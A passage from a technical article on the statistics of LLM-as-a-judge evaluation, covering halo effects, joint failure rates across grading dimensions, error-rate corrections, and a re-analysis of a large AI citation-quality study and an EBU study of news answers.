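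The judges had scored all the criteria in one pass. When Feuer and colleagues had the criteria scored one at a time, the raw scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models did not. They conclude that scoring the criteria together did not cause the problem. But the ranking reflects each model's average scores, so its stability is only weak evidence about halo within individual answers.

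Newer judges that grade one criterion per call seem to separate criteria better. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on SummEval, the summaries Hu and colleagues had used for GPT-3.5. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated every summary. The crowd workers rated the four criteria almost interchangeably, while the experts distinguished between them. The correlations between the judges' scores for different criteria were closer to the experts' pattern, although neither judge grouped the criteria as the experts did.

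Haldar and colleagues also searched the models for features, or patterns of internal activity, that occurred mainly with good or mainly with bad summaries. When they selected features separately from two halves of the data, the two selections for the same criterion overlapped by 86% in Gemma 3 and 83% in Qwen 3.5. For different criteria, the overlap fell to 62% and 40%. The models therefore represent the criteria differently, though this does not prove that they use those features to assign scores.

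Separating the criteria did not guarantee accurate scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judges' agreement with the experts on fluency was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5. The instructions may partly explain the low agreement, because they asked for text without formatting problems and every summary was in lower case.

### Grading criteria separately or together

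The most direct comparison of the two ways of grading is *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026). Three language models graded 5,003 text-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks, split into nine test sets. Each model graded the criteria once in separate calls and once all together.

Of the 27 accuracy comparisons, four showed a statistically significant difference, 16 showed parity to within 5 percentage points, and seven were inconclusive. Grading the criteria together was more accurate in two of the four, by 5.9 and 6.1 points, both on essays by English learners. Separate calls were more accurate in the other two, by 5.3 and 4.5 points. Only the two gains from grading together remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons.

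Individual verdicts changed more than accuracy did:

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between separate and joint grading | Verdicts that change when joint grading is repeated |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The repeated runs covered about a tenth of the texts, but the gap persisted when Rao and Callison-Burch compared both columns on that same tenth. The grading method therefore seems to change verdicts more than normal variation between runs would, though the two sets of runs were eight days apart and the providers may have updated the models in between.

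These results do not settle whether separate calls reduce halo. If a judge's false alarms fall on different answers, its accuracy on each criterion can stay the same while the number of answers it marks as failing several criteria changes greatly.

### Why agreement on each dimension does not validate the overlap

Evaluators usually validate a judge by comparing its grades with human grades, one dimension at a time. The judge that wrongly failed 5% of answers on everything would do well in this check. On each dimension, it would have a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 95%, the right grade on 95% of answers, and a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. A second judge could have the same figures but make its mistakes independently, so no statistic computed separately for each dimension would differ between them. Yet the first would report about 50 triple failures in 1,000 answers, and the second about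 one.

A high correlation with human scores on every criterion doesn't prove that a judge distinguishes between the criteria. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) asked language models to give a single overall score to each piece of writing by second-language learners. These overall scores correlated strongly with human scores for particular aspects of the writing, sometimes more strongly than the models' scores for those aspects. A judge could therefore appear valid on every aspect even if it gave each piece of writing the same score on all of them.

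The solution is to keep each answer's grades together during validation and count how often the judge is wrong on several dimensions at once. A small sample can be enough. In 200 answers, the first judge would be expected to be wrong on all three dimensions in about nine, and the second in 0.02. This check matters most when one judge grades every dimension, as in the citation study by Seo and colleagues.

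### Separate calls and different judges

The simplest precaution is to grade each dimension in its own call. Sunkavalli tested this with six inexpensive judges on 125 essays. Median residual halo fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This experiment was not part of the pre-registered plan. Rao and Callison-Burch found that separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judges had to write a verdict on every criterion either way.

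Some halo probably remains because each call still shows the judge the same text. An evaluator can reduce this by withholding whatever the judge does not need to score a given dimension. For example, a judge scoring source quality needs the source and the subject but not the answer, while one scoring faithfulness needs the claim and the source's text but not the publisher's name. Haldar and colleagues did something similar when they withheld the original article from the judge scoring fluency, which SummEval defines for the summary alone.

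Grading each dimension with a different model helps more, since one model's quirks can't affect every grade. The models should come from different families. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale.

But different models can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language-model judges with Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On 84 errors that Jev had made with high confidence on multi-level criteria, the language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. These are repeated errors on the same criterion, so they do not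 measure how often a faithfulness error in one model coincides with a source-quality error in another. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that changing the model makes the errors independent, and changing it can't help if every judge receives the same blank page.

### Checking joint failures by hand

Having people regrade every joint failure that the judge reports removes the false ones, but it also introduces a bias, because the people regrading don't see the joint failures that the judge missed. The table below uses the earlier judge, which has independent errors, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

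| Judge's grades | Answers | Answers that really have both faults |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfaithful with a poor source | 86 | 58 |
| Unfaithful only | 154 | 14 |
| Poor source only | 189 | 14 |
| Neither | 571 | 4 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **90** |

If people regrade only the 86 apparent joint failures, they will confirm 58. Once they correct the grades for the other 28, the totals will be 221 unfaithful answers and 260 with poor sources, so independence predicts 57 joint failures. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures will then be 1.0, and the selective regrading will have removed a strong dependence from the results.

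Evaluators can avoid this by having people regrade a random sample from every row, including answers that the judge passed on both dimensions. They then multiply each row's share of all answers by the proportion of its sample that really has both faults, and add up the results. With 100 answers from each row of a much larger set, the estimate would be 9%, give or take 1.8 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 answers would give a margin of 2.8 points.

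Halo can affect human grades too. SummEval's crowd workers, for example, treated separate criteria as almost the same. Different people should therefore grade different dimensions, without seeing the judge's grades or one another's.

### Correcting joint rates

An evaluator can also correct the judge's figures mathematically. For a single dimension, the Rogan–Gladen estimator reverses the formula for the observed rate:

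true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The correction therefore subtracts 3.2 percentage points from the observed rate and divides the result by 0.84. The study used a cluster bootstrap to account for uncertainty in the two error rates, but the correction still assumes those rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

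Correcting each dimension separately does not correct the joint rate unless the grading errors are independent. For the judge that wrongly fails 5% of answers on every dimension, the estimator corrects each observed rate of 9.75% to the true 5%. If the evaluator then assumes independent errors and divides the covariance between two dimensions by the product of their J values, the corrected joint rate is also 5%. These figures imply that the two dimensions always fail together, but they actually fail independently, and the true joint rate is 0.25%.

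A joint error table solves this problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimator amounts to inverting a two-by-two table of the chances of each grade given each true result. The same method extends to several dimensions:

1. Have people grade a sample of answers on every dimension.
2. For each true combination of passes and failures, calculate how often the judge assigns each possible combination of grades.
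3. Invert this table and multiply it by the observed share of each combination.

For the judge in the example, the table would show that 5% of answers from every other combination are recorded as triple failures. Subtracting 5 percentage points from the observed triple-failure rate of 5.012% and dividing by 0.95 recovers the true rate, 0.0125%.

The table's size makes it hard to estimate. Two dimensions require 4 × 4 entries and three require 8 × 8, and some rows will have very few cases. A random sample of 400 constructed answers would contain only about 12 triple failures from which to estimate a whole row. An evaluator who needs only one joint rate can instead treat "fails on both" as a single yes-or-no label with its own sensitivity and specificity. For the judge with independent errors, these are 64% and 96.9%, and the estimator corrects the observed 8.6% to the true 9%.

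This shortcut works only for data with a similar mix of faults. The same judge wrongly reports a joint failure in 8% of answers with one fault but 1% of answers with none. Its specificity for the joint label would therefore be lower on a system that produces more answers with one fault, even if the judge had not changed.

Corrections also magnify random error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the Rogan–Gladen estimator becomes unstable when J is small. This is worse for joint rates because the J values multiply. If J is 0.7 on two dimensions, correcting the covariance roughly doubles its standard error. If J is 0.3 on both, the standard error grows elevenfold, and the evaluator would learn more from grading extra answers by hand than from applying the correction. Neither figure includes uncertainty about J itself.

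If a judge reports no joint failures, no correction can recover the true joint failure rate from its results. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, makes this point about single failure rates. A reported rate of 0% leaves nothing to scale up, so only independent human data can bound the true rate. The paper also warns against combining a sensitivity measured on one unit with a failure rate measured on another. An error table built from citations therefore can't be used to correct a joint failure rate for whole answers.

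## A study of 761,495 AI citations, re-examined

Seo and colleagues' *Verified Misguidance*, published in May 2026, uses a dataset they call CiteTrace. The paper publishes only part of the breakdown of failures, but its tables contain enough data to test the claim that the quality dimensions fail independently.

### How Seo and colleagues collected the citations

The questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Seo and colleagues chose 28 communities, on subjects from programming to parenting, in which commercial interests might distort the answers. They drew 400 questions from each, 11,200 in total. Every question was posted in 2018 or later and had a user score of at least 5. Drawing the same number from each community kept Stack Overflow, the programming site with 82% of the eligible questions, from dominating the results.

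Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity answered every question between March 26 and April 9, 2026, using their providers' search tools. They received only each question's title and no instructions about how to cite. The 112,000 responses contained 1,271,046 citations.

The crawler could not retrieve the page for 36.8% of those citations, mostly because a site blocked it or the source was a PDF or similar file, so they never received a full set of grades. It failed on 68% of forum addresses and 55% of blog and social-media addresses, but only 20% of news addresses. Filters for code, fragments and passages that the judge could not evaluate removed another 41,450 citations, which left 761,495.

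Seo and colleagues describe the published failure rates as conservative lower bounds, which is doubtful for source quality. Losing forums and blogs probably lowers that failure rate, but the paper also acknowledges that losing PDFs, many of them official or research documents, raises it. Nobody knows how failures overlap in the missing third.

### How the three scores work

One model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, did all the grading. For faithfulness ("answer–source fidelity" in the paper), it compared the cited passage with the page and chose a grade from 1 to 5. It did not grade the other two dimensions directly. It attached labels to the question and the page, and fixed tables converted the labels into scores:

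- **Source quality ("source suitability")** depends on the page's subject and type of publisher. A forum scores 5 for programming and 1 for medicine.
- **Query fit ("intent–purpose alignment")** depends on the question's intent and the page's purpose. A promotional page, which scores 1 for a factual question, scores 3 for a comparison of alternatives.

A score of 2 or less on any dimension counts as a failure. To check the tables, ten researchers in information retrieval and library science rated every cell of the fit table, and 100 subject experts rated the source quality table. Their average ratings correlated with the tables' scores at 0.87 for fit and 0.94 for source quality.

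To check the judge, three people labelled 200 items for each of its five tasks. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the majority label ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, which is good by the usual standards. But each score from a table depends on two labels. The judge matched the majority on 83.5% of subjects and 83.0% of publisher types, so if those mistakes were unrelated, it would get both right for only about 69% of pages. The equivalent figure for fit is 79%. The error rate for passes and failures is probably lower, because the samples deliberately included many rare categories and a wrong label doesn't always change the result. Still, random labelling errors weaken correlations, and checking each task separately can't detect mistakes that affect several dimensions at once.

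### Failure rates and the trade-off between providers

Of the 761,495 citations, 232,986 (30.6%) failed on faithfulness, 206,518 (27.1%) on source quality and 38,792 (5.1%) on fit. In most faithfulness failures, the judge could not find the claim in the source at all (24.5% of all citations). Most source-quality failures were milder, scoring 2 rather than 1. Source-quality failures were more common on medical, legal and financial pages (38.3%) than on others (21.1%).

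| Provider | Unfaithful | Poor source | Poor fit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% | 4.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% | 5.8% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% | 4.9% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% | 5.9% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% | 3.8% |

Anthropic's models were the most faithful but often cited poor sources. OpenAI's models cited better sources but were less faithful. Official institutions made up 41.8% of GPT-5's citations, and blogs and social media made up 5.3%. For the two Claude models, those shares were 12% to 13% and 32% to 35%. Seo and colleagues call this pattern a fidelity–suitability trade-off.

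Across the ten models, the correlation between source-quality and faithfulness failure rates is −0.67, but the trade-off is uneven. The correlation comes mainly from the contrast between the six models from Anthropic, Perplexity and Google and the four from xAI and OpenAI. The first six all failed on source quality at nearly the same rate, between 30.0% and 33.5%, while their faithfulness failure rates ranged from 12.3% to 34.1%.

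Part of the contrast may also come from how the researchers extracted the passages. Anthropic and Google return the cited text as a block. For the other providers, Seo and colleagues took the last two sentences before each citation marker. They call this conservative because it won't miss the supported claim, but it can include a sentence the source wasn't cited to support, which makes a failing grade more likely. The extraction method can't explain the whole contrast, because the researchers used the same method for Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, and only 18.0% of its citations failed.

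### The case for independence

The main argument is the comparison of triple failures with the product of the marginal rates. Seo and colleagues found 3,174 citations that failed on all three dimensions, or 0.42%, and

0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271 = 0.0042, or 0.42%.

The match is just as good without rounding. The exact counts predict 3,219 triple failures, which differs from the observed number by 45. That is less than one standard deviation (about 57), even if every citation is a separate draw. The match also holds after adjusting for the mix of models. Multiplying the three rates within each model and adding the results gives about 3,155.

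Seo and colleagues also offer a reason for the match, which is that each dimension has a different main driver. They measured how much of the variation in each score goes with the model that wrote the answer and how much with the question's category:

| Dimension | Variation associated with the model | Variation associated with the category |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faithfulness | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Source quality | 4.1% | 2.6% |
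| Query fit | 0.3% | 4.1% |

Faithfulness therefore varies mostly by model, while fit varies mostly by category. Answers to science questions, for example, averaged 4.60 to 4.70 for fit whichever model answered, while answers to questions about professional life averaged 4.00 to 4.47. Source quality also varies by model, but Seo and colleagues identify its distinguishing feature as the high failure rate on medical, legal and financial pages.

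The last argument is that single failures greatly outnumber triple ones. Of all citations, 22.2% failed only on faithfulness, 19.8% only on source quality, and 2.2% only on fit. The paper mistakenly describes the triple group as at least 47 times smaller than the smallest of these groups. The ratio of 47 is for source quality, while the fit-only group is 5.3 times as large as the triple group. Neither ratio is evidence for independence, since independence predicts similar ratios of about 42 and 6.

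The argument about drivers is also weakened by the fact that the model affects both faithfulness and source quality and tends to move them in opposite directions, which alone would make their failures dependent. The paper refers readers to an appendix for a formal chi-square test of pairwise dependence, but the appendix contains only the three arguments above.

### What the published figures imply for each pair

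Since a matching triple count can hide dependence between pairs, each pair needs its own test. The joint rates below are calculations from the published tables, using the earlier method for recovering missing regions. As before, x stands for failures on faithfulness and source quality only, y for faithfulness and fit only, and z for source quality and fit only, here as percentages of all citations. Subtracting the single-only and triple rates from each marginal rate gives

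- x + y = 30.596 − 22.2 − 0.417 = 7.979
- x + z = 27.120 − 19.8 − 0.417 = 6.903
- y + z = 5.094 − 2.2 − 0.417 = 2.477

The solution is x = 6.20, y = 1.78 and z = 0.70. Adding the triple failures back to each gives the inclusive overlaps:

| Pair of dimensions | Joint failure rate | Expected if independent | Joint-to-expected ratio | Odds ratio | Phi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faithfulness and source quality | 6.6% | 8.3% | 0.80 | 0.66 | −0.08 |
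| Faithfulness and query fit | 2.2% | 1.6% | 1.41 | 1.77 | +0.06 |
| Source quality and query fit | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.03 |

None of the pairs is independent. Citations were unfaithful 24.4% of the time when the source was poor and 32.9% when it was adequate. They were unfaithful 43.1% of the time when the source didn't fit the question and 29.9% when it did.

The product rule gets the triple count right because two errors of opposite sign happen to be about the same size. Failures on both faithfulness and fit are 41% more common than expected, which on its own would raise the number of triple failures. But only 19.0% of the citations with both faults also have a poor source, compared with 27.1% of all citations, or 0.70 times the usual rate. The triple count is therefore 1.41 × 0.70 = 0.99 times the expected number.

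### Whether rounding or repeated questions could explain the gaps

The marginal and triple counts are exact, but the three single-only rates are rounded to one decimal place, so each could be off by up to 0.05 percentage points. These errors could shift a recovered joint rate by at most 0.075 points. That is too small to explain any of the gaps between the observed and expected joint rates, which are 1.68 points for faithfulness and source quality, 0.63 for faithfulness and fit, and 0.26 for source quality and fit.

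With 761,495 separate draws, gaps of this size would be overwhelming evidence. The citations are not separate draws, however, because an average of 68 of them answer the same question. A harsh correction is to treat all the citations for one question as a single piece of evidence, which reduces the sample to 11,200 and shrinks chi-square in proportion:

| Pair of dimensions | Chi-square with n = 11,200 | With the least favorable rounding |
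|---|---:|---:|
| Faithfulness and source quality | 75 | 69 |
| Faithfulness and query fit | 44 | 34 |
| Source quality and query fit | 8.2 | 4.2 |

All of these chi-square values exceed the usual threshold of 3.84, and all three pairs also pass Holm's correction for multiple tests. The result for source quality and fit is the most fragile, because its chi-square would fall below the threshold if the sample were equivalent to fewer than about 5,300 independent citations, whereas the link between faithfulness and source quality would remain significant with 600.

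### Moving the failure thresholds

Seo and colleagues checked whether the choice of threshold affected their ranking of the models. They moved one threshold at a time and reported the number of triple failures under each rule, but did not compare the new counts with the product of the new marginal rates. The full distribution of scores makes that comparison possible:

| Failure rule | Triple failures | Expected if independent | Ratio |
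|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 or less on every dimension | 3,174 | 3,219 | 0.99 |
| Faithfulness: only a score of 1 | 2,593 | 2,582 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness: 3 or less | 3,278 | 3,333 | 0.98 |
| Query fit: only a score of 1 | 1,006 | 949 | 1.06 |
| Query fit: 3 or less | 14,290 | 16,198 | 0.88 |
| Source quality: only a score of 1 | 744 | 666 | 1.12 |
| Source quality: 3 or less | 12,407 | 7,176 | 1.73 |

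Moving the faithfulness threshold changes little, which is not surprising for the looser rule because so few citations have a faithfulness score of 3. But if sources with a score of 3 count as poor, there are 73% more triple failures than independence predicts. Even with the sample cut to 11,200, that excess would be more than seven standard deviations. After the same correction, the 12% shortfall under the looser rule for fit would be less than two standard deviations, so it could be due to chance.

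The excess comes from citations with borderline sources. Of the roughly 16,700 citations that fail on both faithfulness and fit, 9,233 (55%) have a source-quality score of exactly 3, compared with 33% of all citations. These sources pass under the published rule but fail under the looser one, which almost quadruples the number of citations that fail on all three dimensions.

The scoring tables may explain why so many of these citations are borderline. Company pages score 3 for source quality in seven of the ten subjects, and a company page that promotes a product usually fails on fit. Forums score 3 in four subjects and fail on fit for factual questions. The agreement at the published threshold therefore depends partly on which side of that threshold companies and forums fall.

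### How much comes from mixing ten models

Pooling models with opposite weaknesses lowers the joint failure rate for faithfulness and source quality relative to the product rule. To find out by how much, multiply each model's two failure rates and average the products, weighting each model by its number of citations:

| Pair of dimensions | Expected from pooled rates | Expected if independent within each model | Observed |
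|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faithfulness and source quality | 8.30% | 7.80% | 6.62% |
| Faithfulness and query fit | 1.56% | 1.59% | 2.19% |
| Source quality and query fit | 1.38% | 1.40% | 1.12% |

The mix of models accounts for 0.50 percentage points, or about 30%, of the 1.68-point shortfall in citations that fail on both faithfulness and source quality. The rest must arise within models. On average, a model's citations have both faults about 15% less often than they would if the faults occurred independently at that model's own failure rates. For the other two pairs of dimensions, adjusting for the model makes almost no difference.

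Provider identity accounts for only about 7% of the variance in individual scores for faithfulness, 4% for source quality and 0.3% for fit. Most of the variation is among citations from the same provider, so changing the mix of providers can't change the overlap much. This is consistent with the paper's finding that provider identity explains 88% to 96% of the variance in citation quality, because that figure describes differences between the ten models' average scores.

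Pooling questions on different subjects could also account for some of the links between quality dimensions. It can't explain much of the link between faithfulness and source quality, because faithfulness hardly varies by subject category. It could explain more of the link between source quality and fit, since both vary by category. The published tables do not give joint rates by category, so this can't be tested with them.

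### From citations to whole answers

Seo and colleagues also report how many answers contain at least one failure of each kind. If every answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had exactly the model's average of 12.7 citations, and each citation failed independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one unfaithful citation would be

1 − (1 − 0.1307)^12.7 = 0.83, or 83%.

The actual share was 62.9%. The same calculation for poor sources gives 99%, but the actual share was 70.6%. This suggests that failures of the same kind cluster in the same answers, leaving more answers without any.

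But the number of citations varies from answer to answer, which alone lowers the predicted share, because answers with few citations often contain no bad ones. If the counts followed a geometric distribution, in which low counts are the most common and a few are very high, the predictions would drop to 66% for unfaithful citations and 85% for poor sources. The faithfulness gap could therefore come mostly from varying counts. The gap for poor sources is harder to explain that way, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably tends to put its poor sources in the same answers.

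The answer-level figures also give a lower limit on the share of answers with both an unfaithful citation and a poor source, because the share with at least one of these two faults can't exceed the share with any fault. For GPT-5 mini, 85.7% of answers have an unfaithful citation, 36.7% have a poor source and 89.7% have some fault, so at least 85.7 + 36.7 − 89.7 = 32.7% must have both. If the two faults were independent across answers, 31.5% would have both.

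| Model | Answers with an unfaithful citation | Answers with a poor source | Both, at least | Both, if independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 91.8% | 54.2% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 90.1% | 57.3% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.8% | 54.4% | 48.2% | 47.8% |
| Sonar | 87.1% | 55.6% | 48.7% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.7% | 36.7% | 32.7% | 31.5% |
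| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.8% | 56.3% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.9% | 70.6% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 56.4% | 49.1% | 26.3% | 27.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.6% | 51.8% | 16.1% | 18.4% |

For seven of the ten models, even the minimum overlap is higher than independence would produce. Some margins are tiny, but the true overlap is larger than the minimum whenever some answers fail on fit alone. For the other three models, the overlap could be above or below that level.

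So the two faults tend to occur together less often than independence would predict in single citations but, for most of these models, seem to occur together more often than that in whole answers. Both results can hold because an answer with twenty citations has more chances to contain each fault than an answer with two, so the number of citations acts as a shared cause.

### Pages that the crawler barely captured

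Some of the dependence between citations may come from the crawler. For example, the first question in the released data is about faculty and students sharing a university locker room. At least 18 citations from three models point to the same Stack Exchange discussion, but the crawler recorded only 104 characters of text for that page. The judge gave all 18 the lowest grade for faithfulness. It had almost none of the discussion to check them against, so it had little basis for a higher grade.

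Seo and colleagues tried to filter out such pages, but they rejected only text that was shorter than 50 characters or matched known blocking messages. The paper's description of the data gives a minimum page length of 3,000 characters, but the released file includes pages as short as 100.

Blocked forum pages would distort the pairs in the same directions as the recovered results. The judge can often recognize a forum from its address, so the page still gets its normal score for source quality, which is a pass in seven of the ten subjects. The citation is then scored as unfaithful but adequately sourced, which makes failures on faithfulness and source quality look negatively related. If the question asked for a fact, a discussion page also fails on fit, which adds to the joint failures on faithfulness and fit.

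Long documents may have a similar problem. Many pages in the released data have a recorded length of exactly 10,000 characters, which suggests that the crawler or a later step cut them off. If the judge was given only the first part, it would have failed accurate claims from later in the document. Official reports and research papers are often long, so this error would affect good sources most. It could also exaggerate the trade-off, because OpenAI's models cite these sources more than any others.

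We can't tell from one question how common these errors are. They wouldn't make the claim of independence true, because that claim is about the same grades that turn out to be dependent. But because of these errors, we can't safely conclude that AI systems are really more faithful when they cite poor sources.

### How close the dimensions come to independence

The associations are weak. The largest phi is about 0.08 in absolute value, so knowing whether a citation has a poor source explains less than 1% of the variation in whether it is unfaithful. The constructed answers used throughout have a phi of 0.23 for the same pair. The product rule predicts that 52.0% of citations have at least one fault, close to the 53.3% obtained by adding up the recovered regions.

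The rule does worse at predicting the overlaps themselves. It predicts about 12,800 too many citations that are both unfaithful and poorly sourced, and about 4,800 too few that are both unfaithful and a poor fit. The true number in the second case is 41% higher than predicted, although phi is small because poor fit is rare. The odds ratios for these two pairs, 0.66 and 1.77, fall well outside the range of 0.8 to 1.25 suggested earlier for approximate independence. The odds ratio for source quality and fit is 0.74, but because of rounding it could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.81, so it may fall just inside that range.

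Given the correlations between citation grades at the published thresholds, it is therefore defensible to call the grades "nearly independent", but not "statistically independent", the phrase Seo and colleagues use. Their advice to measure the three dimensions separately doesn't depend on statistical independence. It depends on a system being able to do well on one dimension and badly on another, and the large single-only groups are enough to support that.

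The released table makes most of these indirect calculations unnecessary. Each row lists the three scores, the model, the question and the length of the page. Anyone can count all eight regions, repeat the count within each model and at every threshold, resample whole questions to get confidence intervals, and check whether the associations hold after excluding the shortest pages.

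## Which causes link failures in AI answers

The citation grades in Seo and colleagues' study are close to independent, but failures in whole answers seem to overlap more. The covariance formula implies that a cause links two failures only if it changes the risk of both.

Several causes could link failures: poor evidence, hard questions, the subject or language, a weak model, too many requirements in one request, and the length of the answer. The best data for comparing these causes come from a study of AI answers about the news.

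### Overlapping failures in 2,709 news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked all four assistants the same 30 questions, and together the broadcasters covered 14 languages.

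The study's three main criteria don't exactly match the dimensions used so far. Sourcing is mostly about faithfulness, but the journalists also marked answers down for unsuitable sources or a lack of links. Accuracy is whether the answer is factually right, whatever its sources say. Context is whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer, which is close to query fit.

The journalists found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of answers, with accuracy in 20% and with context in 14%. If these three failed independently, the share of answers with at least one of them would be

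1 − 0.69 × 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.525, or 52.5%.

The study also had two smaller criteria, and including them could only raise this figure. But only 45% of answers had a significant problem on at least one criterion, so the failures overlap more than they would if they were independent.

Combining the data from four assistants could in principle produce this result, so the table below repeats the calculation for each one. It uses the EBU's counts for general accuracy and leaves out misquotation, which the 20% figure includes.

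| Assistant | Accuracy | Sourcing | Context | At least one, if independent | Any criterion, observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 19.9% | 23.6% | 10.0% | 44.9% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18.4% | 15.4% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 37% |
| Gemini | 13.9% | 71.6% | 12.6% | 78.6% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 35.6% | 30% |

Failures overlap within all four assistants. Their answers had a total of 1,688 significant problems on the three criteria, and at least about 480 of these were a second or third problem in the same answer. If the criteria failed independently within each assistant, there would be about 290 such problems.

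Gemini's gap looks small because 71.6% of its answers failed on sourcing, so the share with any problem couldn't be lower than that. The observed 76% is more than a third of the way from the 78.6% expected under independence to that minimum. By the same measure, ChatGPT and Copilot are about 42% of the way and Perplexity is 29%. Much of Gemini's sourcing problem also came from how it presented answers, since 42% of them had no link to any specific page, which counted as a significant problem whether or not the answer was right.

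Part of the overlap probably comes from the definitions. A false statement usually isn't in the cited source, so a single error can make an answer fail on both accuracy and sourcing. The definitions of accuracy and context both mention misleading the reader. A halo effect may also contribute, because the same journalist graded an answer on every criterion, and a general impression of the answer could have influenced all the grades. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written the answer, which rules out prejudice against a brand. Project teams then checked every significant problem the journalists reported, which could remove false alarms but not find missed failures.

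The published counts also don't show which pairs of criteria overlap.

### Poor or missing evidence

One poor source can cause several failures. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer relied on a satirical radio segment. It presented the satire as fact, altered a quotation, linked to an unrelated video and gave almost no context. Relying on a serious news report instead would probably have prevented most of these faults, though not the wrong link.

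But an answer can be faithful to a poor source. Euronews (2025) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which six chatbots repeated a fabricated claim about a Moldovan politician. Several of them linked to sites in a Russian propaganda network. An answer that correctly reports a false claim from such a site is faithful but inaccurate, so poor sources affect accuracy more directly than faithfulness.

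Missing evidence should link incompleteness with unfaithfulness, provided the model still tries to answer. *CoverageBench* (2026) points out that the model has no opportunity to include a fact the search doesn't find, so the answer is likely to be incomplete. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems that work in several steps, adds that models can make unsupported claims when the retrieved passages are on the right topic but lack the necessary facts. An invented claim can then guide the next search, which spreads the error.

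*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from them. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages. The no-passage condition used a different instruction, so the two conditions aren't strictly matched. Because the model declined, the poor evidence left the user without an answer but produced no invented claims.

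Other models make up answers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked models about things that did not exist in the documents supplied. With about 128,000 tokens of text, the small model Granite-4-Tiny fabricated an answer 96.3% of the time, and Qwen3-Next-80B did so 9.6% of the time.

To see how much this matters, suppose the evidence is missing for 20% of questions and every answer to those questions is incomplete. Suppose also that when the evidence is available, 10% of answers are incomplete and 5% are unfaithful, independently of each other. The table applies the three measured fabrication rates to this hypothetical case.

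| Chance of fabricating when evidence is missing | Unfaithful answers | Unfaithful and incomplete | Expected if independent | Joint-to-expected ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 96.3% | 23.3% | 19.7% | 6.5% | 3.0 |
| 9.6% | 5.9% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.4 |
| 0% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.4 |

When the same evidence is missing, the two failures are strongly linked in one model but occur separately in another. Developers can also change which happens. *VisRAG2.0* (2025) trained a model that answers questions about images to rely more on its evidence. When retrieval failed, the trained model declined to answer somewhat more often and gave fewer wrong answers.

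### Joint results on coverage and citation support

The most useful data would be grades of the same answers for both coverage (how many of the important facts they include) and citation support. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), human assessors graded multilingual reports on both. Grading citation support took 25,032 judgments on whether a document supported a sentence, and the assessors counted a sentence as supported only if every document it cited fully supported it. An evaluator could use grades like these to count the reports that do badly on both coverage and citation support.

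*Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) comes closer to an experiment because it changes the passages a model receives, then measures both coverage and the share of factual sentences that the cited documents support. It also measures how many of the facts in the passages reach the answer, which separates search failures from writing failures. But these results are averages, and an improvement in both coverage and support wouldn't show that poor coverage and unsupported sentences had been occurring in the same answers.

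Some coverage scores are linked to citation scores by definition. In *Beyond Relevance* (2026), the main coverage measure counts a fact only if the answer cites a document that contains it, so a correct fact with a bad citation lowers both scores. A second evaluator in the same study counts the fact regardless of its citation, which makes it better for testing independence.

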